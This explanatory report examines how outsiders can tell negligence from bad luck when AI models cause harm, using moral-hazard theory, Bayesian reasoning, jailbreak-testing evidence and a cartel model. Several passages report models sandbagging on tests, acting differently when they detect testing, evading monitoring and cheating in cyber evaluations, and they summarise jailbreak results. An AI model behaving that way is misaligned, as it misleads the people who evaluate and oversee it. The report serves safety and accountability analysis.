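# Telling Negligence from Unavoidable Failure When AI Models Cause Harm

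## Why a harmful failure does not by itself show a broken promise

The developer of an AI model is the company that trains it and decides how to test it, which safeguards to add and when to release it. Large developers make safety promises about these decisions, which are public statements that they will take a given precaution or keep a given risk below a given level. Many developers gather these promises in a safety framework, a published document that lists the risks they test for and what they will do at each level of risk.

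Harmful failures still happen. A harmful failure is an event in which a model causes or enables harm that its developer meant to prevent. For example, someone may find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should stop. Someone may discover a dangerous capability months after release. An agent, a model that acts on its own through software tools, may damage a system it should not have accessed.

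Users, victims, courts, regulators, investors and the press then have to judge the developer from outside. They can see the harm, but not whether engineers ran the tests, how they read the results, or whether a manager overruled them. They want to know whether the developer took reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible developer would take given the likelihood and size of the harm and the cost of preventing it. Failure to take such care is negligence, though a legal claim needs more than that. But some failures are unavoidable, because reasonable care, given what anyone could have known at the time, would not have prevented them.

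Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard. One party's conduct affects others, who cannot observe it and must infer it from results. (Hidden information is a different problem. It concerns, in the terms of *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), what type of party one is dealing with before the interaction starts.) The economist Bengt Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, wrote the simplest version as

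x = e + ε

where e is effort that nobody else observes, ε is everything outside the agent's control, and x is the result that everyone sees. A bad x can come from low effort or from a bad draw of ε. His original paper, *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), has the example of a machine repairman whose effort determines the expected time until a breakdown, while the actual time is random. Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that the machine runs for twelve months on average after careful work and six after sloppy work. It will then break down within three months 22% of the time after careful work and 39% of the time after sloppy work. An owner whose machine stops in the third month has learned something about the repairman, but not much.

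### The four cases

Suppose there are 100 careful developers and 100 careless ones, and that in a given year 30% of the careful developers and 70% of the careless ones have a harmful failure.

| | No harmful failure | Harmful failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 careful developers | 70: care, and nothing went wrong | 30: unavoidable failure |
| 100 careless developers | 30: carelessness that luck has hidden | 70: carelessness, and something went wrong |

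Outsiders who judge by results alone will blame 30 careful developers who had bad luck and clear 30 careless ones who had good luck. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a background paper on Holmström's prize, similarly says that tying managers' pay to the share price alone rewards good luck and punishes bad luck. It adds that an insurer who could see every careless act could pay for true accidents and refuse to pay for recklessness.

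The two errors are equally common only because the failure rates, 30% and 70%, add up to 100%. When failures are rare, wrongly clearing a careless developer is much more common than wrongly blaming a careful one. If 1% of 100 careful developers and 10% of 100 careless ones have a failure in a given year, one careful developer has a failure and 90 careless ones have none. People argue publicly about the eleven failures, and the 90 careless developers go unnoticed.

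### Why models fail by chance

A language model builds its answer by drawing each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list of candidates. The same request can therefore be refused once and answered the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models five times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the draws. At the most random setting he tried, between 12% and 24% of the requests, depending on the model, did not get the same kind of answer (refusal, partial help or full help) all five times. Some of that variation came from the AI judge that labelled the answers, and the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages may not carry over to those models, although the mechanism does.

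Even a very unlikely failure will happen regularly if a model answers enough queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, which produce one harmful answer a day on average. About 37% of days will still pass without any, so a day without a harmful answer proves little.

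Testing cannot find every harmful failure, because there is no limit to what people may type and attackers look for inputs that testers missed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Even a much larger test can miss rare failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a method that OpenAI researchers built to imitate real use by having a new model write the next reply in past conversations with an older one. They note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million. A developer that ran this test in good faith would have only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure.

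A developer has to stop testing at some point. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats the decision as a trade-off between the cost of more tests and the risk from undiscovered failures, since some kinds of failure may remain unseen however long testing lasts. After each test, the paper's procedure computes an upper bound on the probability that the next output will contain a new kind of failure. The developer stops once that bound falls below a threshold it has chosen, which is never zero. If the threshold is one in 100,000 and the developer then serves a million requests a day, up to about ten outputs a day could contain kinds of failure that testing had not found, even though the testing worked as designed.

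A failure that the tests missed may still have been foreseeable. Jones and colleagues also showed that developers can forecast some failures too rare to appear in a test. They measured how likely each test query was to draw out the bad behaviour, then extrapolated from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. A developer that could have made such a forecast but did not has a weaker claim that the failure was bad luck. Developers also choose the stopping threshold, and one in 100,000 may be sensible for rude answers but reckless for weapons advice.

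### Broken promise, poor care, and cause

In public arguments about a failure, people tend to treat three questions as one: whether the developer broke a promise, whether it took less than reasonable care, and whether the lapse caused the harm. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

A developer might promise to test every model for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and do both thoroughly. It might then release an agent that can move money without checking whether the agent would commit fraud to reach a goal, even though outside researchers had warned of this. If the agent steals from bank accounts, the developer has kept every promise but has quite plausibly been negligent. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, and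 finds it plausible that the developer would be liable. The paper adds that courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) argues that following industry standards does not protect a developer either if the whole industry lags behind acceptable precautions. If complying with regulations or industry standards does not settle whether a developer took adequate care, keeping promises it wrote for itself can hardly do so.

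A developer can also break a promise without causing harm. Suppose it promises four weeks of outside testing before release but ships after three. The testers finish the fourth week anyway and find nothing, and nobody is harmed. Whether the developer was careless is open, since three weeks may have been enough. No negligence claim can succeed, because the law requires an injury. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may get a traffic citation but is not negligent in law. Outsiders still have reason to care about the broken promise, because the developer may cut testing again when the missing week would matter, but no harmful failure will alert them to it.

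A developer's lapse may not have caused the harm that followed. If the developer skipped its promised biological-weapons test and criminals later used the model to write fraudulent emails, skipping the test did not cause the fraud. Causation is harder to settle when the skipped precaution was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Choi expects developers to argue that additional safety measures could not have prevented the injury, and sometimes they will be right. In the table above, 70 careless developers suffered a failure. If care lowers the chance of failure from 70% to 30% and never causes a failure itself, about 30 of those 70 would have suffered one anyway, but we cannot tell from the results alone which ones.

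### Promises of conduct and promises of results

How much a harmful failure reveals about a broken promise depends on what the developer promised. "We will test before release" is a promise about what the developer will do. A harmful failure is at best indirect evidence that the developer broke it, because even good tests miss some problems. The direct evidence is the test records, which the developer holds.

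"The model will not do X" promises a result, so a single failure does show a broken promise, however careful the developer was. The failure shows little else, because a model that produces a million outputs a day will eventually break an absolute promise even if its developer is careful. The more natural complaint is that the developer should never have made the promise.

A developer can also promise a rate, such as fewer than one harmful answer in a million. One failure does not break that promise. To tell whether it was broken, outsiders would need to know how many failures occurred and over how much use. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers state, before release, the misbehaviour rates they expect, and later compare them with what users encounter. This would make such promises checkable, at least by whoever holds the usage data. The worst of their own forecasts, for one behaviour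 of one model, was too low by a factor of 21, which gives some idea of how hard these rates are to predict.

Neither a pure promise of conduct nor a pure promise of a result is clearly better. A developer that promises "we will test" can keep its word with a token test. A promise of a result covers what outsiders care about, but it makes the developer answerable for luck. The law offers a similar choice. Negligence depends on conduct, whereas under strict liability, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a company may have to pay for harm it caused even if it took all due care.

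### How far one failure should move an outsider

Outsiders who cannot see how a developer acted can still ask how strongly a failure suggests carelessness. The measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the failure is if the developer was careless than if it was careful.

Likelihood ratio = P(failure, if careless) ÷ P(failure, if careful)

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

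odds of carelessness after the failure = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an outsider initially thinks carelessness and care are equally likely, and a failure has a 60% chance with care and an 80% chance without it. The failure is 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33, times as likely without care, so after one failure the odds of carelessness are 1.33 to 1 and its probability has risen from 50% to 57%. If the chances are instead 1% with care and 10% without, the failure is 10 times as likely without care, so the odds become 10 to 1 and the probability of carelessness rises to 91%.

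| Chance of failure with care | Chance without care | Likelihood ratio | Carelessness after a failure | Carelessness after no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 1.33 | 57% | 33% |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 91% | 48% |

The last column gives the probability of carelessness when no failure occurs. Where failures are common even among the careful, the absence of a failure is more informative than a failure, and it lowers the probability of carelessness from 50% to 33%. Where failures are rare, it lowers the probability only to 48%, so it provides almost no information.

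Much of the argument after a real failure is about these two chances. The developer's defenders say it could have happened to anyone, meaning that the chance was high even with care. Critics say it doesn't happen to companies that take proper care. Neither side can prove its case by pointing to the harm. The probability of carelessness also depends on the starting odds. If only one developer in ten is careless, the same ratio of 10 brings the probability to 53% instead of 91%, and the ratio of 1.33 brings it to 13%. Even an outsider who is 91% sure of carelessness still has to ask whether the developer broke a promise and whether the lapse caused the harm.

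Holmström found that the best incentive contract uses the same ratio inverted, with care on top. The contract cuts the agent's pay when the result is evidence against effort, and cuts it more when that evidence is stronger. The severity of a result is not always part of that evidence. His example is burglary insurance where locks and alarms affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes. The size of the loss then adds no information about the owner's precautions beyond the break-in itself, so the insurer should charge a fixed deductible and pay the rest. Likewise, if a developer's precautions affect only whether an AI agent gets out of its test environment, the escape is evidence about the developer's care, but the amount of damage is not. If the developer also had ways of limiting the damage, such as a quick means of shutting the agent down, the amount of damage is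 evidence too, because it depends partly on whether the developer kept them in working order.

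## What failures and failure counts reveal about care

How much a harmful failure should change an outsider's view of whether the developer was careful depends on how likely the failure was with care and without it. Those chances are very different for a jailbreak, a dangerous capability discovered after release, and a harm so rare that it appears only in mass use.

### Jailbreaks

The fullest public evidence on jailbreaks is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. Its testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of malicious requests. By the time of the report, they had found one for every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

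If experts can break every system, the chance of a break is close to 100% whether or not the developer took care. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so an outsider who thought carelessness 50% likely before the break should still think it about 50% likely afterwards.

The effort experts need varies much more. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. Its testers broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. They needed more than seven hours and a new method to break the second. The UK government presented this as a 40-fold improvement between model generations, but two systems are too few to support such a broad claim.

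The effort needed to break a system is also more closely tied to the developer's conduct. The UK AI Security Institute found that, across the models in a public attack competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much the developer invests in building, testing and deploying them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that expert testers can break 5% of careful developers' systems within an hour and 60% of careless developers' systems. A break within the hour is 12 times as likely if the developer was careless, so it raises the probability of carelessness from 50% to 92%. If the system lasts longer than an hour, the probability falls to 30%, even though the testers eventually break it.

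Outsiders need to compare jailbreak times for similar content and similar kinds of models, though. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak took five hours for biological content and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The gap partly reflects developers' priorities and partly arises because fewer harmless requests resemble requests for biological weapons, so a developer can block the dangerous ones without annoying many users. Davies also reported that open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, are 15 times easier to break. Users can remove their safeguards, and the developer cannot repair a copy it no longer controls. A quick jailbreak of such a model is therefore weak evidence of how well the developer built the safeguards, and outsiders should ask instead whether releasing the parameters was reasonable.

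Newer tests mostly fit the same pattern. The news site The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final fix. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, with a system card describing the model's testing and safeguards. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had used over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. According to the security company Penligent, the same card states that the institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. A developer can evidently search extensively and still miss jailbreaks that outside experts find.

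Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 may be an exception. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that, three days after release, its own staff, the US government, the UK institute and private firms had not found a universal jailbreak despite attacking the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic added that someone would probably find one eventually.

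### The suspension of Fable 5

The statement was a response to a much smaller bypass. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Washington cited national security, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and induced the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

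Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic classed the bypass as minor. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and in Anthropic's view the Amazon method got only requests of that kind through.

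Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model, because the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. This implies that careful developers suffer narrow jailbreaks about as often as careless ones, which would put the likelihood ratio close to one. The UK institute's results make that plausible, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in the argument and is the source of nearly all the public detail about the bypass. The suspension also does not show that the government thought the company careless, since a government can restrict a product it considers dangerous however well the maker behaved.

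Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The speed of the fix raises the question of why Anthropic had not done this before release, but it does not settle whether the company was negligent. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, so going without it may have been a sensible compromise.

Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score jailbreaks on four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone can obtain the technique. The scores are meant to measure severity, but the last criterion is also useful evidence about care. Before release, a careful developer would have tried the methods already circulating online.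 The first is more like the burglar's haul in Holmström's example, which measures the loss but not necessarily the quality of the precautions.

### Capabilities found after release

Anthropic knew that the underlying model was good at finding vulnerabilities and had built the safeguards for that reason, so the Amazon report did not expose a capability that Anthropic had missed. When a dangerous capability surfaces only after release, the developer's tests have understated what the model can do. This can happen to a careful developer in several ways.

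The most common reason is probably that users equip the model better than the testers did. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and ways of splitting up a task. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best outside scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with the best model using a basic scaffold. In the institute's own cyber tests, two weeks of concentrated work on the scaffold raised a leading model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points without any change to the model itself. The improved version also had to process only about 13% as much text to reach a 25% success rate.

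Testers also work under limits that a determined user may not share. The institute says it often cannot fine-tune the models (train them further on chosen examples), does not give them as much computing time as they could use, and does not always build a scaffold for the task. It warns that it may therefore underestimate the most that models can do.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute confirmed that models can do this when instructed to, but it found no sign of unprompted sandbagging in more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests. In a few cases, models detected that they were being tested and acted differently. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI's Astra, a newer model, could underperform on tests without detection when researchers told it to evade monitoring.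 After such a finding, a developer would have little justification for relying on its monitors to rule out sandbagging. Blaming sandbagging for a particular missed capability would still require evidence that it happened.

Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer by cheating has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure, so an outsider cannot assume that every score is a minimum estimate of ability.

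Careful testers know about these gaps, so they can allow for them. Suppose a developer plans to add extra safeguards once its model solves 20% of a set of hard cyber tasks. The model solves 15%, and the developer releases it without the safeguards. Six months later, a user with a better scaffold reaches 25%. The improvement is no larger than the one the institute obtained in two weeks, so the developer could have foreseen it and should have left more room below its threshold. If the user had needed a technique that nobody had thought of at release, the same 25% would be much weaker evidence of carelessness.

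The most useful thing to know about a late discovery is therefore how much work it took. An outsider who finds the capability in an afternoon with ordinary tools has good reason to suspect that the developer hardly looked. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided doubled at least every eight months between early 2023 and mid-2025. Given that trend, a developer whose last model fell just short of a dangerous threshold has little reason to be surprised when the next one crosses it.

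### Forecasting rare harms

Jones and colleagues forecast harms too rare to appear in a test. They start from the elicitation probability, their term for the chance that a given query will produce the harmful behaviour when sent once. A query that the model refuses every time in a short test may have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. The researchers estimated this chance either by sampling many answers to the same query or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer.

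They then looked at the worst query in the set. The more queries people send, the worse the worst one is likely to be, and the increase follows a regular pattern. If p is the elicitation probability, the researchers convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory predicts, under fairly general conditions, that these points will lie close to a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect in use.

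With invented numbers, the forecast might run like this:

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces harm when sent once |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

Between the first two rows, the number of zeros falls by a third, from six to four. The method assumes that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. A developer that saw no harmful answer in 1,000 queries would therefore predict that a user who took the worst of 100,000 queries and sent it 60 times would get a harmful answer about once.

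The main experiments used requests for instructions on 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated use of up to 90,000 queries. Across these settings, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores instead of focusing on the extremes, was too low in 72% of cases. The choice of method matters for safety because a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is.

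Harm can also become likely without any especially bad query. If 500,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%. The researchers also forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 queries. Using 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. A factor of 20 can be the difference between a tolerable risk and an intolerable one, but a developer still learns far more from the forecast than from a test that finds no harmful answers.

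The method has not been tested under the conditions in which developers most need it. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and simulated use from the same source, so they did not study attackers who change tactics after a refusal or users who find new purposes for a model. The simulated use was at most 1,000 times larger than the test. They argue, but could not show, that the trend continues to billions of queries. They also ran the experiments on models from 2024.

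An inaccurate forecast is poor evidence of carelessness, since an honest developer will sometimes greatly underestimate a risk. But a developer that forecast a high risk and released the model unchanged knew the risk it was taking. Outsiders see only the harm, so they cannot tell the two cases apart.

### One failure, or how many?

What a single failure means depends on the exposure, which is the number of uses, attempts or hours over which failures could have occurred. Suppose a careful developer's model fails on average once in 10 million uses, and a careless developer's model fails once in a million.

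| Uses | Chance of at least one failure with care | Chance without care | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 9.6 |
| 10 million | 63% | over 99.9% | 1.6 |
| 100 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.0 |

A failure in a model's first 100,000 uses is strong evidence that its developer was careless. By 100 million uses, every developer will have had a failure, including the careful ones, so having had one is no longer evidence of carelessness. News of a single failure in a widely used model is therefore very weak evidence against its developer, however shocking the failure is.

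The number of failures is still informative. Over 10 million uses, the careful developer should expect one failure and the careless one ten. Exactly one failure would be about 800 times as probable for the careful developer, while exactly five would be 12 times as probable for the careless one. An outsider who hears only that "failures occurred" cannot tell whether there was one failure or five.

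### What a clean test proves

A developer may report that it ran 3,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1 in 1,000. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no failures is below 5%, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. Dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately the same upper limit.

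A rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the test does not show that. The developer would need about three million tests without a failure to claim, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a million.

Passing every test also doesn't separate careful developers from careless ones very well. If a careful developer's true failure rate were 1 in 100,000 and a careless one's were 1 in 10,000, the careful developer would pass all 3,000 tests 97% of the time and the careless one 74% of the time.

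### Testing a promised rate

Now suppose that a developer promises at most one failure per million risky requests, and outsiders learn of five. If failures are independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. With an expected number of failures λ, the chance of exactly k is

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) ÷ k!

The expected number of failures at the promised rate equals the number of risky requests in millions. The last column is the sum of the chances of exactly five failures, exactly six, exactly seven and so on.

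| Risky requests | Failures expected at the promised rate | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.5 | 0.02% |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 million | 2 | 5% |
| 5 million | 5 | 56% |
| 10 million | 10 | 97% |

If the failures occurred over 500,000 requests, the developer either broke its promise or had extraordinarily bad luck. At 2 million requests, the evidence suggests a broken promise but doesn't establish one. At 10 million, the developer did better than it promised, since the promised rate would produce ten failures on average.

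The 5% in the third row is the chance of seeing at least that many failures if the developer kept its promise. It is not the chance that the developer kept its promise, which also depends on how trustworthy the developer was to begin with. Outsiders should also be careful about which developers they test. If 100 developers each handled 2 million risky requests and failed at exactly the promised rate, about five of them would have five or more failures by chance, and those would be the ones in the news.

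### Missing exposure

Checking a failure count against a promised failure rate requires the number of risky requests, which outsiders rarely have. In its objection to the suspension, Anthropic referred to a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". That figure measures exposure, but it doesn't show how many requests were risky. If one in 1,000 of 200 million users makes a single risky request, there are 200,000 risky requests, and five failures would be almost impossible at a promised rate of one per million. If one in 20 of those users does, there are 10 million, and five failures would be fewer than expected at the same rate.

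The developer usually knows or could estimate the right denominator for a failure rate, but it also decides which requests count as risky. If it counts every question about chemistry as risky, the failure rate will look tiny. A promised rate means little unless the developer defines the denominator beforehand and someone else can check it.

Success rates on a test set do not show how much harm a model causes in use. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a large improvement on that test. But OpenAI chose the requests because they were hard, and it has other safeguards in case the model does not refuse, so multiplying the remaining 8.5% by the number of users would not give an estimate of harm.

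### Failures that share a cause

The calculations so far treat failures as independent. In practice, failures can share a cause, as when one person posts a jailbreak online and thousands of others use it. Suppose that failures always come in groups of five with a common cause, while the average rate stays at one per million. Over 2 million requests, there would be 0.4 groups on average, and the chance of five or more failures would be 33%, compared with 5% if failures were independent. Over 500,000 requests, the chance rises from 0.02% to almost 10%, so five failures are much weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent.

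Tests have the same problem. If the 3,000 clean tests were really 30 requests in 100 wordings each, and the wording made no difference, the developer has run only 30 independent tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. The UK AI Security Institute allows for this in its capability tests. It usually repeats each task ten times but calculates its margin of error from the number of tasks, because running one task ten times provides little information about the others.

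Outsiders should not simply count a thousand copies of one failure as a single failure. The first may have been unavoidable, but once the developer knows of it, how many more occur depends on how quickly it acts. The later failures are therefore better evidence about its care than the first. OpenAI says that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. A developer with such a process should not have the same failure for months. Closely related failures are harder to judge because similar methods can remain after a fix. According to Penligent, the UK institute expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to turn up methods similar to those OpenAI had already blocked.

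### Failures that nobody reports

Outsiders count the failures they hear about, and a careful developer may find more of its own. Suppose one developer has 40 failures, finds half of them and publishes what it finds. Another has 200, finds only 5% and publishes those too. The public record will show 20 failures for the first developer and 10 for the second, although the second actually had five times as many as the first.

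After the suspension, Anthropic announced that it would invite security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and would monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. If the number of known jailbreaks then rises, the reason may be only that more people are looking. A developer with no such channel can truthfully say that it has received no reports. Anthropic's statement in June that nobody had disclosed to it a concerning jailbreak that led to harm was also weaker evidence than it may have sounded, because the model had been public for three days and a criminal with a working method would have had no reason to disclose it.

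Counts are easier to interpret when the same people look equally hard for failures in every model. For example, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, two models from the same developer, with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Each model's exposure to attack is then known exactly, and the developer has no control over which failures come to light. But the result covers only those attacks, and real attackers may prefer others.

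### Comparing developers

Even with good counts, outsiders may not know what failure rate a careful developer could achieve. Comparing developers gets around some of this difficulty. Holmström's equation for a result, x = e + ε, can be split further. If c stands for the difficulty that all developers share, such as a new kind of attack, and A and B are two developers, then

x_A = e_A + c + ε_A
x_B = e_B + c + ε_B

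and subtracting one from the other gives

x_A − x_B = (e_A − e_B) + (ε_A − ε_B)

Comparing developer A's failures with developer B's removes the effect of the difficulty they share. If everyone's models failed more often this year because attackers got better, the comparison is unaffected. But it also adds B's luck to A's, so comparing developers helps only if the shared difficulty varies more than each developer's own luck does. With many developers, one can compare A with the average of the rest, whose luck largely cancels out.

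The same idea makes failure counts easier to use. Suppose two developers have equal exposure and ten failures between them, nine at A and one at B. If their failure rates were the same, each failure would be equally likely to occur at either developer, and the chance of A having nine or more of the ten would be about 1%. This calculation requires only the ratio of their exposures, not the actual amounts. If A had nine times as much exposure as B, we would expect a nine-to-one split from equally careful developers.

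Comparing models is also the best answer to the defence that every model can be broken. The UK AI Security Institute found that, even among very recent models, some took experts many hours to break while others fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. The developer of a model in the second group cannot blame the general state of the technology. The institute does not name the models or companies it compared, so users and investors cannot tell which developers' models were easy to break.

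The comparison also has to account for differences in attackers and attack methods. A model that is better at cyberattacks attracts more capable attackers, and a model released later faces attack methods that did not exist when its rival came out. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If the institute breaks a model in an hour with that technique, the result is weak evidence that the developer did worse than one whose model took seven hours to break in 2025.

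A more serious weakness is that comparing developers hides the carelessness they share as well as the difficulty they share. Suppose four developers each have 40 failures per million risky requests, when reasonable care would have reduced the rate to 4 per million. Each can point out that it is no worse than the others. If outsiders penalise only the worst performer, the group has no reason to improve, since all four can cut their precautions together without changing the ranking.

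To detect this, outsiders need a standard other than the developers' current average. They can compare a developer's safeguards across its own products. If its safeguards hold for hours against biological requests but for 10 minutes against requests of another kind, it evidently knows how to build stronger ones, though it may have good reasons for not using them everywhere. Outsiders can also compare a model with a later one, but with more caution. OpenAI attributes Astra's higher refusal rate partly to new training techniques, and a developer cannot be at fault for omitting a technique that nobody had invented. If the technique was already available and the whole industry left it out to save money, a developer cannot defend itself by showing that its failure rate matches its competitors'.

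## Punishing bad outcomes without finding fault: the Green–Porter model

Outsiders who cannot tell carelessness from bad luck can still give a developer a reason to be careful by refusing to deal with it for a while after every harmful failure, regardless of fault. The best-known analysis of such a policy concerns cartels, groups of firms that agree to produce less so that the price stays high. Each member would gain by secretly producing more than its share, and the others cannot see whether it has. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) showed how a cartel can deter its members from overproducing without investigating them.

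### How the cartel works

The firms sell identical goods at a single market price, which all of them observe. Each firm knows its own output but not anyone else's. The price is

price = θ × P(total output)

where P falls as total output rises, and θ is a random shock to demand that nobody observes. A low price may mean that a firm has overproduced, or only that customers wanted less that week.

The firms follow a simple rule:

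1. In normal periods, each firm produces its agreed share of a restricted total.
2. If the price falls below an agreed level, the trigger price, every firm switches to the larger output it would choose if there were no cartel. Economists call this the Cournot output.
3. This price war lasts for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price in the meantime.
4. The firms then go back to their restricted shares until the price next falls below the trigger.

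A firm's expected profits over all future periods are then worth

V = N/(1 − β) + (M − N)/(1 − β + (β − βᵀ)F)

where M is its expected profit in a normal period and N its expected profit in a period of price war. F is the chance that the price falls below the trigger in a normal period, and the war lasts T − 1 periods. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to profit one period later. The first term is what the firm would earn if there were no cartel. The second is its gain from the cartel, which shrinks as wars become longer or more frequent.

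A firm that overproduces in normal periods raises M, because it sells more at a high price, but it also raises F. The cartel holds together if, at the agreed output, the loss from raising F is at least as large as the gain from raising M. Green and Porter give the example of an industry with weekly prices, a 2.5% chance each week that the price falls below the trigger, and price wars that last ten weeks. Cooperation lasts 40 weeks on average, so there is about one price war a year.

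### Why the war must follow when nobody has cheated

Economists had usually taken a price war as a sign that a cartel was breaking down. In an earlier theory by James Friedman, a fall in price revealed cheating with certainty, so the threat of retaliation prevented cheating and no price war ever occurred. In Green and Porter's theory, price wars recur even though no firm ever cheats. Every firm can work out that the others have no reason to overproduce, so when the price falls, they all know that demand was weak, but they start a price war anyway.

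If the firms instead ignored the low price because nobody had cheated, each would expect them to ignore the next one too. Each could then overproduce without risking a price war, so they all would. The firms can be sure that nobody cheated only because they fight a price war whenever the price is low.

That explains why the firms would want such a rule, but not why any of them would obey it once the price has fallen. In Green and Porter's model, they obey because no firm can do better by refusing. When all the others are producing their Cournot output, a firm earns the most by doing the same, and it would only lose sales if it held back alone.

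The theory applies to a narrow kind of industry. Conditions must be stable enough for firms to know the relevant probabilities. All firms must see the same signal, and that signal must be an imperfect guide to their conduct. Firms must also be unable to tell which of them might have cheated, which is why a price war hurts the whole industry.

### The same rule for an AI developer

This adaptation to AI safety was made for this report, and its numbers are invented. In each period, a trusted developer earns b and secretly decides whether to spend c on care. A harmful failure then occurs with probability p if the developer took care and with a higher probability q if it did not. After any failure, users abandon the developer for T periods and then return. While they are gone, the developer earns nothing and spends nothing on care.

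Let V be the value of the developer's future earnings while users trust it, and δ its discount factor. A punishment phase of T periods costs it

K = δ(1 − δᵀ)V

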